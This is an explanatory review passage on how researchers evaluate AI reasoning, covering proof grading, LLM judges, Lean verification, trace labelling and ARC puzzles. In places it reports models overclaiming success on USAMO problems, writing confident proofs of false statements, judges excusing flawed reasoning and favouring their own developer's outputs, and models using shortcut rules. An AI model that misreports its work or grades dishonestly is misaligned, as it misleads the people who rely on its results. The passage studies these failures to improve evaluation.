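Models have become much better at writing sound proofs since the 2025 USAMO study, so its results are a poor guide to what leading models can do now. In that study, the best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, earned 12.6 of 42 points, or 30%. Most models earned less than 5%, although they almost always claimed to have solved the problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics testing platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 competition.

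Leading models can write unsound proofs when asked to prove false statements. For another MathArena benchmark, BrokenArXiv, researchers take results from new mathematics papers, alter them to make them false, and ask models to prove them. Any claimed proof must therefore contain an unsound step. A model succeeds if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. These failures show that a confident, complete-looking proof is weak evidence of soundness. They don't show that the models' proofs of true statements, which benchmarks normally use, are unsound.

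Small errors also occur in solutions that reach the right answer. For *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) wrote 150 templates for engineering problems, such as finding the volume of a chemical reactor. A program fills in the numbers and computes the answer and every intermediate quantity. In an October 2026 version of the study, another program recalculated the arithmetic shown in eleven models' solutions.

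The program flagged an arithmetic mistake in 0.6% of the right answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 14.3% of those from Claude Sonnet 5 and 23.2% of those from Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same score for final answers, 98.8% and 98.7%, so checking only the answers wouldn't have revealed the difference in flagged mistakes between them. The program has more chances to find a mistake when a response shows more arithmetic. It could check about ten calculations per response from Qwen3-235B, but only about three from DeepSeek.

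Solutions with wrong answers may also contain much sound working. Among the four models with the lowest scores, up to 25% of wrong answers came from solutions that had reached every intermediate quantity. Grading against an answer key gives these solutions no credit.

### How accurate are the graders?

All these rates depend on the graders. Gull and colleagues had three experts label 300 solutions step by step and compared the labels with two automatic checks, the arithmetic program and an LLM judge that read the remaining steps. The arithmetic program's flags were usually right (an expert confirmed 171 of 189), but together the two checks found only 36% of the flawed steps that the experts had marked in solutions with correct answers. The program's low rates therefore mean that it caught few slips, and it may have missed others.

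Misstated rules are harder to catch than arithmetic errors. The researchers planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers. The programs flagged none of them, and four LLM judges flagged at most about a third.

LLM judges are particularly weak at grading reasoning when the answer is right. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and introduced flaws into the reasoning without changing the answer. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the working with a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, using instructions and examples showing that such flaws should lower the grade.

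All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. As graders, they accepted at least 90.5% of the sound solutions with right answers and rejected at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. But when flawed reasoning led to a right answer, o1 noticed a fault only 25.2% of the time and GPT-5 51.6%. The best grader, Claude Fable 5, noticed one 83.4% of the time. Process reward models, which are designed to grade steps, had similar trouble.

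In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The spoiled solution asserts that there must be 20 trucks, citing an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" instead of calculating the number. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with explaining that the number of trucks plus twice that number makes 60. It dismissed the invented principle as a matter of style.

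Sun and colleagues attribute such mistakes to answer confirmation bias. A model that can solve the problem often works out the answer, finds that it matches, and then overlooks or excuses the flaws. To test this, they took spoiled solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models reversed 50.5% to 87.3% of their verdicts. A reversal alone could just mean that the model had detected the wrong answer. But in a closely related experiment, the researchers altered the models' activations as if the answer were wrong, and the models also became more likely to point out the flaw in the reasoning.

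Some of the planted flaws are milder than others. Deleting or shuffling steps makes a solution incoherent by Lee and Hockenmaier's definition, but each remaining step may still be true, and a reader can fill the gap. The models did worst on solutions with deleted steps, and people were also close to chance on these. Most models recognised circular arguments. The low scores are strong evidence that models don't grade as instructed, but weaker evidence that they would accept a plainly false step.

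The 195 people in the study rejected 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers and solved 80.8% of the problems themselves. They graded better than most of the models but solved fewer problems. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people saw only school-level problems, while the models also graded competition problems, which were harder for the models to grade.

Olympiad proofs provide another test of LLM judges. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme and a correct solution, and asked them to mark the USAMO attempts. Two models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, were far too generous. o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while the experts gave them 0.9. The third model, o4-mini, was closer to the experts but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

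A year later, *Beyond Benchmarks* compared grades from three newer judges with grades that people had reviewed. The table shows the scores for three models' proofs on the 2026 USAMO.

| Proofs by | After human review | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
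| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

The judges agreed on the best proofs, and those that graded generously erred most on the worst proofs. GPT-5.4 was very accurate, but the human reviewers checked grades that an automatic system had already assigned. They might have disagreed with GPT-5.4 more if they had graded the proofs from scratch.

Judges do better when researchers tell them what to look for. On IneqMath, a single judge that assessed whole solutions agreed poorly with people, so Sheng and colleagues used a separate judge for each type of flaw. Three of these judges matched the human labels in 91% to 96% of cases, and the one that checked calculations did so in 71%. Pham and colleagues found that one model's F1 score for detecting unsupported steps rose from 68.8 to 77.5 out of 100 when they gave it a list of error types. F1 combines the share of flags that are right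 with the share of flawed steps found. The best judge they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81.5.

A step grader that works on wrong answers may not work on right ones, so a benchmark's makers need to test it on solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. If they have a second group of people label a sample, they can also estimate how many flaws the grader misses and correct the score.

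### Computer-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes replace the grader. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and it comes with a program that checks them. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and results it has already accepted. A confident tone or a correct final answer can't make it accept a flawed proof.

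People still have to check that the model proved the intended theorem. A translation of a theorem into Lean might accidentally include contradictory conditions, from which anything can be proved. For ArXivLean, a MathArena benchmark based on recent research papers, a language model translates the theorems and a human expert checks each translation. A separate tool checks that the model being tested hasn't altered the statement.

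Such proofs are much harder to write than ordinary ones, because the model has to spell out details that a mathematician would skip. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 proved only 17.1% of the ArXivLean theorems, some of which may need thousands of lines of code. Later models have done much more. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean.

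People need to grade the steps only where the Lean code doesn't cover a manuscript's main theorem. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had withdrawn three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Lean would reject a proof if a wrong sign broke a step, but it wouldn't detect a wrong sign in the theorem's statement if the altered statement were also true.

A checked proof is sound, but it does not show how the model found it. The model might have worked out the argument, adapted one from a paper in its training data, or kept the only success among thousands of attempts, and the finished code could be the same in each case. On ArXivLean, models can run code, search Lean's libraries and save useful results as they work, so the final proof may omit most of what they tried. Lean can also fill in parts of a proof automatically, so the model may not have worked out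 those parts itself.

None of this matters if a benchmark is only meant to measure whether a model can produce correct proofs. If its makers also claim that a high score shows original mathematical reasoning, they need evidence about where the proofs came from, such as the failed attempts and a search for similar arguments in earlier papers.

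## Which solution strategies appear in large sets of traces?

Researchers sort traces by strategy to find out how often each method occurs. Step grades don't show this, because different methods can be equally sound. On the fraction item, for example, converting to tenths and converting to decimals would get the same mark. One person could read the 180 traces behind the five choices-only strategies, but 100,000 are too many for a person to read, so large studies rely on LLM judges.

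### How researchers label traces

The work usually has five steps:

1. Choose a set of labels, such as "common denominator", "decimals" and "elimination", and define each one.
2. Divide the traces into sentences or passages, or treat each trace as a single unit.
3. Have an LLM judge label every unit.
4. Have people label a sample, and calculate how well the judge agrees with them, for instance with Cohen's kappa.
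5. Compare how often each label occurs in different models, on different kinds of item, and in right and wrong answers.

The labels can come from a theory of human thinking. In the 1980s Alan Schoenfeld analysed hundreds of hours of video of students and mathematicians thinking aloud, and divided their work into episodes such as reading, analysing, exploring and verifying. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applies his seven kinds of episode to models and adds an eighth for stating the answer. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) draws more widely on cognitive science to define 28 elements. These include properties of good reasoning (logical coherence), ways of controlling one's own thinking (goal management), ways of organising knowledge (cause and effect)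 and operations (backtracking). *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) uses nine behaviours, grouped using research on how people monitor their own thinking, and adds labels for failures.

Labels from theory allow comparisons between models and people, but they can miss model habits that people don't share. *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to derive the labels from the traces.

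| Study | Labels | Unit | Judge | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Fan and colleagues | 8, from theory | Sentence | GPT-5 | People labelled 7,067 sentences |
| Li, Kargupta and colleagues | 28, from theory | Passage | GPT-4.1 | Two people labelled pilot traces to help write the instructions |
| Nyandwi and colleagues | 9 behaviours, plus failures | Whole trace | GPT-4o | People checked 120 traces; three other models labelled 600 |
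| Chen and colleagues | Derived from the traces | Sentence or whole trace | Llama 3.3 70B | Whether the labels reveal which model wrote a trace |

The checks on these labels vary in strength. GPT-5 gave the same label as people to 86.3% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.83, though all those sentences came from solutions to nine problems. In the study by Nyandwi and colleagues, people agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of decisions about six important behaviours. But across all the behaviours, the average kappa between GPT-4o and each of the other models was only 0.46 to 0.56. Li, Kargupta and colleagues don't report how well GPT-4.1's final labels agree with people's, so small differences between the 28 elements in their study deserve little weight.

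### How models divide their effort in mathematics

Li, Fan and colleagues gave 100 olympiad-level problems to 15 models and had GPT-5 label all 410,991 sentences in the responses. Reasoning models followed a fairly regular sequence. They mostly read, analysed and planned at the start, calculated in the middle, and verified more and more towards the end.

The table shows the share of each response, in tokens, that went to four of the eight kinds of episode.

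| Model | Analysing | Exploring | Carrying out | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.8% | 9.2% | 36.4% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 25.6% | 11.6% | 36.9% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 13.0% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 2.6% | 40.8% | 4.8% |
| o1-mini, final response only | 23.0% | 0.7% | 42.0% | 4.3% |

The two Qwen rows are the most informative because they describe the same model. With reasoning off, it spent about two thirds of its response carrying out a method and almost none looking for one. The last row is for o1-mini, a reasoning model whose traces OpenAI doesn't release. Its final responses look like those of a model that doesn't explore, so labelling only the visible text would lead to the wrong conclusion about its strategy.

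The mix of strategies also depends on the items. With reasoning on, verification made up 55.9% of Qwen3-32B's response on 50 grade-school word problems, about five times the share on olympiad problems. A model's strategies on one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to its strategies on another.

### How models differ from people

To compare models with people, Li, Kargupta and colleagues wrote 30 problems that need no specialist knowledge. Ten were story problems with definite answers, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended case analyses. They collected 1,346 usable think-aloud transcripts from 236 people recruited online, and 450 traces from 15 models, one per model for each problem. They also labelled 192,212 other traces, which have no human counterpart. They count these as coming from 18 models, though one of the 18 is a collection of 18,000 curated traces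 about images.

One of the diagnosis problems describes a friend who is warm in person but takes a day or two to answer texts. A person and the model Olmo-3-7B both blamed a mismatch in communication styles. The person reached that answer partly by reflecting on why prompt replies mattered to them. The model broke the situation into parts, discussed "the user" as an outside observer, and used more than twice as many words as the person.

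Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 were more common in the models' traces, even after adjusting for length. For example, models scored much higher on laying out steps in order, with 1.82 against 1.09 for people on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). People scored higher on awareness of their circumstances and of their own limits. The models' lead may be partly because people who think aloud leave out steps they do automatically.

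Models' scores also changed differently from people's when problems became less well defined. The table shows the changes from story problems to case analyses.

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying individual steps | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Evaluating overall progress | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Managing goals | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Awareness of own knowledge and limits | +0.12 | −0.16 |

Models checked their work much less on problems with no definite answer. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that the models learned to verify in training that rewarded checkable answers. If so, a tester who sees a model check its algebra carefully can't assume it will be as careful with a business case.

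### Why do wrong traces still look coherent?

In people, a wrong answer usually came with disordered reasoning. Their transcripts averaged 1.81 for logical coherence when the answer was correct and 1.02 when it was incorrect. The models' traces averaged 1.94 and about 1.77. On the case analyses, GPT-4.1 found coherence clearly present in 99% of the models' traces, so the label was almost useless for predicting whether an answer was right.

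Li, Kargupta and colleagues offer the explanation that human speech follows thinking and so breaks down when thinking does, whereas a language model may produce consistent text by default. A model can also reason coherently from a false premise, as did the one that wrongly claimed salt helps ice form and so chose sand for an icy sidewalk.

The size of the contrast is less certain. Based on the published averages, only about 90 of the 450 model traces were incorrect. "Incorrect" is also a loose term here, because it means GPT-4.1 judged the answer worse than a reference answer. For open-ended questions, the reference was a response from Claude Sonnet 4.5. By that standard, 836 of the 1,346 human answers were incorrect. Some of those people may have reasoned well enough but expressed themselves badly, which alone would link low coherence to "incorrect" answers.

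Other labels did differ between the models' correct and incorrect traces. Verification averaged 0.79 in correct traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones, while evaluation of progress averaged 1.06 in correct traces and 0.46 in incorrect ones. In people, the clearest sign of a wrong answer was talk about their own limits. Controlling and monitoring made up 25% of the reasoning in incorrect transcripts and 17% in correct ones, mainly because people said things like they weren't good at this type of problem. A reader who looks for such admissions in a model's trace will probably miss most of its failures.

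### Labels derived from the traces

Chen and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 two traces on the same question, written by different models under neutral codenames, and asked it to describe how the reasoning differed. Llama then looked for those features in other traces, and a simple classifier used them to predict which model had written each trace. Whenever the classifier failed, Llama proposed more features. The process stopped after 20 consecutive rounds with no new features.

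The researchers applied this method to 24,444 traces from 12 models on science, mathematics and coding questions. When two models differed substantially in size, origin or specialism, the labels identified which one wrote a trace 80% to 100% of the time. In comparisons between Qwen3 models of different sizes, the labels were on average 11.7% more accurate than other researchers' fixed list of behaviours.

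They also picked up habits that few people would have thought to list. Seed-Coder, a model whose reasoning training used only coding data, wrote a Python function for 20% of the MATH-500 problems and then simulated running it. Qwen3-8B used code-based reasoning on only 2%, and those problems contained code for a diagram. On chemistry questions, two Qwen models that can't process images "visualised" molecules by writing out their structural formulas.

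Models with similar benchmark scores can solve the items in different ways. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B both answered about 98% of a set of questions about Python code correctly, but Qwen3-14B spent more steps working through the code with example inputs, while QwQ-32B concentrated on what each input contributed to the result. If the questions are meant to measure how well a model predicts what code will do, either process seems acceptable, and the difference is no reason to distrust the scores.

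Labels that identify a model don't necessarily describe its main strategies. A habit that two models share can't distinguish them, however important it is, and the search can stop once it has found enough differences. Some labels also judge the quality of the reasoning and reveal little about strategy. For example, "inconsistent application of scientific principles" was more common in the wrong answers of the smallest Qwen model.

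### Do successful traces show which strategies work?

Nyandwi and colleagues measured how strongly each behaviour goes with right answers, using 15,282 traces from 15 small models on six benchmarks. For a behaviour b, they define

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent).

On MATH-500, models trained to reason at length corrected themselves in 54.6% of traces, against 12.5% for models without such training, and expressed uncertainty in 43.5%, against 8.1%. But these behaviours had low lift. The behaviours with the highest lift were ones that reasoning training had barely increased, such as confidence calibration (expressing as much certainty as the reasoning justifies).

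The first three columns of figures below cover all the text-only models. The last column comes from a separate test in which one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, attempted 250 mathematics problems eight times each, so the researchers could compare attempts at the same problem.

| Behaviour | Right when present | Right when absent | Lift (points) | Same-problem difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
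| Confidence calibration | 99.6% | 20.0% | +79.6 | +30.5 |
| Self-correction | 71.3% | 58.9% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Testing hypotheses | 62.7% | 61.7% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 51.4% | 65.3% | −13.9 | +0.6 |

The order in the last column is the same, which Nyandwi and colleagues read as confirming their ranking, but the gap between calibration and self-correction shrinks from 67 points to 4. A likely reason is that models correct themselves more on hard problems, which they more often get wrong anyway.

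Suppose a model corrects itself on 10 of 100 easy items and 60 of 100 hard ones. On the easy items, it is right all 10 times when it corrects itself and 81 of 90 times when it doesn't. On the hard items, it is right 24 of 60 times when it corrects itself and 12 of 40 times when it doesn't. Accuracy is 10 points higher with self-correction on both kinds of item, but over the whole test it is 49% with self-correction and 72% without. The lift is −23 points entirely because most of the corrections occur on hard items.

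The same problem affects the study of olympiad mathematics. Li, Fan and colleagues tried to predict from 500 labelled traces whether the answer was right. A larger share of exploring predicted a wrong answer, while moving from exploring to monitoring or further analysis predicted a right one. But their statistical model did not account for problem difficulty, and harder problems may simply lead to both more exploring and more wrong answers.

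Another weakness of the confidence calibration figure is that GPT-4o was given the correct answers when it labelled the traces. It labelled only 0.6% of the traces with wrong answers as well calibrated. The definition concerns the strength of the reasoning, so careful but mistaken solutions should qualify fairly often. A judge given the correct answer may treat any confidence in a wrong one as misplaced, in which case the label mostly repeats the correctness score. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that good calibration was also rare, at 3.4%, in right answers that GPT-4o labelled lucky guesses. But GPT-4o assigned both labels, so a general negative judgement of a trace could have influenced both.

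Their failure labels are more directly useful to test makers. On LogiQA2, a logical reasoning benchmark, models without reasoning training outscored reasoning models, 58.4% to 54.1%, even though they skipped necessary steps in more of their traces (34.2% versus 20.3%). If skipping steps raises a model's score on a benchmark, that score is doubtful evidence of logical reasoning.

### Experiments that change the strategy

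To find out whether a strategy causes success, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the answers. Three of the studies tried this.

Nyandwi and colleagues told Qwen3-4B either to adopt the high-lift behaviours or to express doubt at every step. On MATH-500, the first instruction raised accuracy from 84.8% to 90.6%, and the second lowered it to 80.2%. But the first instruction increased calibration, one of the behaviours it asked for, by only 3.4 points, and slightly reduced another. It also reduced expressions of uncertainty by 21 points, so the accuracy gain could have come from the model expressing less doubt.

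Li, Kargupta and colleagues found that models most often began by working towards a solution, whereas successful traces tended to begin by picking out the relevant facts. They wrote instructions that followed the order of elements in successful traces. These raised the average accuracy of the five strongest models from 59.0% to 64.3%, with a gain of 18.8 points on dilemmas, but the five weakest models did worse with them. The gain on dilemmas may be partly due to Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing both the instructions and the reference answers for open-ended questions, since guided answers may have scored better for resembling Claude's. The study also compared the instructions with no instructions, so any detailed plan might have helped.

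Chen and colleagues had small Qwen models edit their own reasoning traces. Each model summarised its trace as a list of steps, added or removed steps to match the habits that went with right answers, and expanded the list into a full trace again. This improved accuracy on the GPQA science questions by 3.3% to 5.7% for three of the four models. Traces that the models summarised and expanded without editing did worse, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the gain. This is the best evidence of the three that the habits matter, although editing also gave each model another look at its own working.

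### What expert readers add

In *Beyond benchmark scores* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI asked mathematicians to read about 30 traces from OpenAI's o3-mini on FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. They found that the model relied heavily on its wide knowledge of the relevant mathematics and on long calculations. It often guessed at a general result from informal reasoning instead of proving it, and was less creative and precise than a professional mathematician.

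A sentence-by-sentence labeller would probably have recorded much of this as analysing and carrying out, and missed that the key step was a guess. FrontierMath problems have answers that a program can check, so a well-informed guess can earn full credit. Thirty traces are too few to estimate how often this happens, and o3-mini is now far behind the leading models. But expert readings like this can help researchers choose labels for a larger study.

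### Do the labels match real groups?

All these labels describe a trace's text, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek-R1 went through the options three times even though a probe could already read its answer, and a judge would have labelled that passage as exploring or verifying. Nyandwi and colleagues trained probes that could detect several of the behaviours they labelled in Qwen3-4B's activations, and they take this as a sign that the labels are not arbitrary. But they recorded those activations while the model reprocessed its finished trace, so the probes may only have picked up the content of the text.

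The categories may also be less distinct than their names suggest. Researchers can test this by representing each trace as a list of numbers, grouping similar traces by computer and calculating a silhouette score. For one trace, let a be its average distance from the other traces in its group, and b its average distance from the traces in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

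A score near 1 means that the trace sits well inside its own group, 0 means that it lies on the border, and a negative score means that it is closer to another group. For example, a trace whose average distance is 2 from its own group and 10 from the nearest other group scores 0.8. *Learning How to Cube* reports a score of only 0.088 for a clustering of 2,000 traces, which means that the groups overlap heavily. A trace would get that score if its two distances were 9.12 and 10.

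A low score can result from the numbers used to represent the traces, which may reflect topic or vocabulary more than method. Overlapping categories can still be useful, as "tall" and "short" are even though most people are in between. But a claim that a model uses strategy A on 60% of items and strategy B on 40% depends on a judge being able to tell A from B. If most traces lie near the border, a small change in the label definitions could reverse those percentages even if the model solves the items the same way.

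## Do models find the intended rule in puzzles?

Classifying a solution is easier when the item's maker has written down the intended method in advance. Researchers can then ask a model what rule it followed and compare its answer with the maker's rule. Many use the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. It is unrelated to the school science benchmark also called ARC.

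### How an ARC puzzle works

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, called demonstrations. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge, only concepts that children typically acquire before the age of four, such as what counts as an object.

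People see the grids as pictures, while models usually get them as text, with a number for each colour. Here is a very small puzzle of this kind.

| | Colours | Text version | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | blue, yellow, cyan | 1 4 8 | 4 (yellow) |
| Demonstration 2 | magenta, grey, red | 6 5 2 | 5 (grey) |
| Test | green, brown, orange | 3 9 7 | ? |

The intended rule is to keep the middle cell, so the answer is 9, or brown. Keeping the median number also fits the demonstrations, because 4 is the median of 1, 4 and 8, and 5 is the median of 2, 5 and 6. A solver using that rule would answer 7, or orange. Someone looking at the colours would be unlikely to think of the second rule, because colours have no numerical order. If the test row were 7 6 3, both rules would give 6 and the score couldn't distinguish them.

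*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced a simpler set of puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles, and each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 items.

### Right answers from unintended rules

After ARC's 2024 competition, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a set of ARC puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such scores show that models reason with the intended concepts. The paper distinguishes performance (the score) from competence (the ability the test is meant to measure).

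The models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted the 480 ConceptARC items, both as text and as images. Each model had one attempt per item and had to give an output grid and a rule in ordinary language. The human data came from a study by Moskvichev and colleagues, in which online participants saw the items as images and described their solution only if they got the grid right.

With text input and medium reasoning effort, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73.0% for people on their first attempt. People averaged about 91% with three attempts, so many of their first errors were probably slips.

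The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three classes:

- **Correct-intended:** the rule fits the demonstrations and uses the concept the puzzle's makers had in mind.
- **Correct-unintended:** the rule fits the demonstrations but relies on some other pattern.
- **Incorrect:** the rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude gave essentially that rule. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations, so it is correct-unintended, although it produced the wrong test grid. o3 removed all the smallest objects, which doesn't fit the demonstrations. On a puzzle much like the one in the table above, Claude listed the least common numbers in order and picked the second smallest, which gave the right answer.

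Such sorting involves judgement. When four annotators independently classified 192 rules, they agreed 84.8% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.70.

The next table covers runs in which models worked from text at medium effort and could run Python code. Access to Python slightly lowered o3's score. The last four columns break down each solver's correct grids.

| Solver | Right grids | Correct-intended | Correct-unintended | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
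|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People (images) | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of the grids it got right, so its text score overstates how often it found the intended rule. Beger and colleagues put the human figure at about 7%, but they couldn't classify nearly a fifth of the human rules. Excluding those rules raises the figure to 9%. Assuming they all missed the intended concept raises it to 26%, still slightly below o3's. People therefore seem to use the intended concepts more often, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

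The comparison with people is also uneven because people never saw the puzzles in their numeric text form. If they had, they might have used some of the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this.

Some unintended rules did not involve colour numbers. In puzzles about overlapping shapes, the intended concept might be which shape is at the bottom. Claude instead picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, which happened to be the bottom shape's colour. In another puzzle, only two answers were plausible, so a rule that missed the concept would still give the right answer about half the time. Whether a model should be marked down for using a rule that works but that nobody intended is a separate question.

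Newer models also depend on the numbers to some extent. The researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", which doesn't affect the intended rules, and tested GPT-5.2 on two public sets of ARC puzzles. On the original set, its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, it fell from about 23% to about 15%. GPT-5.2 may have been using numerical shortcuts, or it may have had more practice with the usual format. Chollet and colleagues found signs of such practice in another model, whose reasoning trace used ARC's colour names although the prompt hadn't mentioned them.

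### Wrong answers from intended rules

With images, the scores were misleading in the opposite direction. The table below shows the share of all 480 items on which each model produced the right grid and the share on which it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. The intended-rule figures for text combine the published shares for right and wrong grids.

| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
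|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

When given puzzles as images, Gemini found the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid. The models often misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Such visual errors appeared in 49% of o3's classifiable responses and 77% of Gemini's. If the benchmark is supposed to measure abstract reasoning and not visual perception, this is an example of what Messick called construct-irrelevant difficulty.

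In the text columns, o3 outscored Claude by about 20 points, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often. Claude was worse at turning its rules into grids, and it lost some marks only because of formatting. Accepting other layouts, such as rows separated by commas, would have raised Claude's text score from 55.0% to 59.2% with Python and from 60.2% to 72.5% without it.

These results depend on whether the stated rules reflect how the models reached their grids. To check, the researchers compared each rule with the grid that came with it, leaving out unclear rules and invalid grids. The two matched in over 90% of cases for every model, with both text and images. This shows that most of the rules were related to the answers. It is weaker evidence that the rules produced the answers, because a model could have come up with a rule afterwards to justify its grid. The check is most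 informative when a faulty rule predicts exactly the wrong grid that the model gave, since a textbook explanation added afterwards would be unlikely to predict the same error.

The classes describe a model's general tendencies better than its approach to a particular item. When the researchers ran 48 items three times, the overall shares hardly changed, but a model's rule fell in the same class all three times on only about 55% of the items. They acknowledge that they didn't try high reasoning effort or other prompts, and classified rules for only one benchmark. The three models are now well behind the leading ones, so the percentages are out of date.

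### Ten tests for each rule

A shortcut that works on one test grid may fail on the next, so more test grids should expose more shortcuts. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates puzzles for the same 16 concepts and used it to make 1,600 new ones, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. They checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous demonstrations.

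All the models tested had publicly available weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test grids right. It solved at least one test grid in 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.17%.

If the model had a perfect rule for some puzzles and solved no grids in the rest, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. If it had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1%. The actual figure is in between, so the model often had an approach that worked only some of the time.

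That could be a partial rule, or the right rule applied with occasional errors. A model that uses the right rule but has a 10% chance of error on each grid will solve all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Classifying the model's stated rules, as Beger's team did, would help separate these explanations. One experiment suggests partial rules are common, at least in small models. A model trained only on these puzzles solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles when it had three examples of each rule, and in 58.3% when it had 24.

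Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activations after the third demonstration to see how the model represents the puzzles internally. They measured how often two puzzles that shared a feature had closer activations than two that didn't. Chance would be 50%. At the layer where grouping by action was strongest, the figure was 73.4% for puzzles with the same action, such as recolouring or removing objects, and 64.5% for puzzles with the same intended concept. Two puzzles that involve moving objects might therefore have similar activations even if one is about "inside and outside" and the other about "above and below".

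The model may still have picked up the concepts, because a puzzle's intended rule includes an action as well as a concept, and a solver needs both. The researchers also point out that they found only a correlation and haven't shown that the model uses this grouping to solve the puzzles.

More recent models also rely on familiar patterns. In ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark from the same organisation, the solver has to discover the rules of small games by playing them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for known ones such as Tetris and Frogger. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out that it had to rotate a piece and then place it, but pursued the wrong goal and scored 0%.

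### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The difference between knowing a rule and carrying it out was also central to a dispute that began in June 2025. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard solution moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks.

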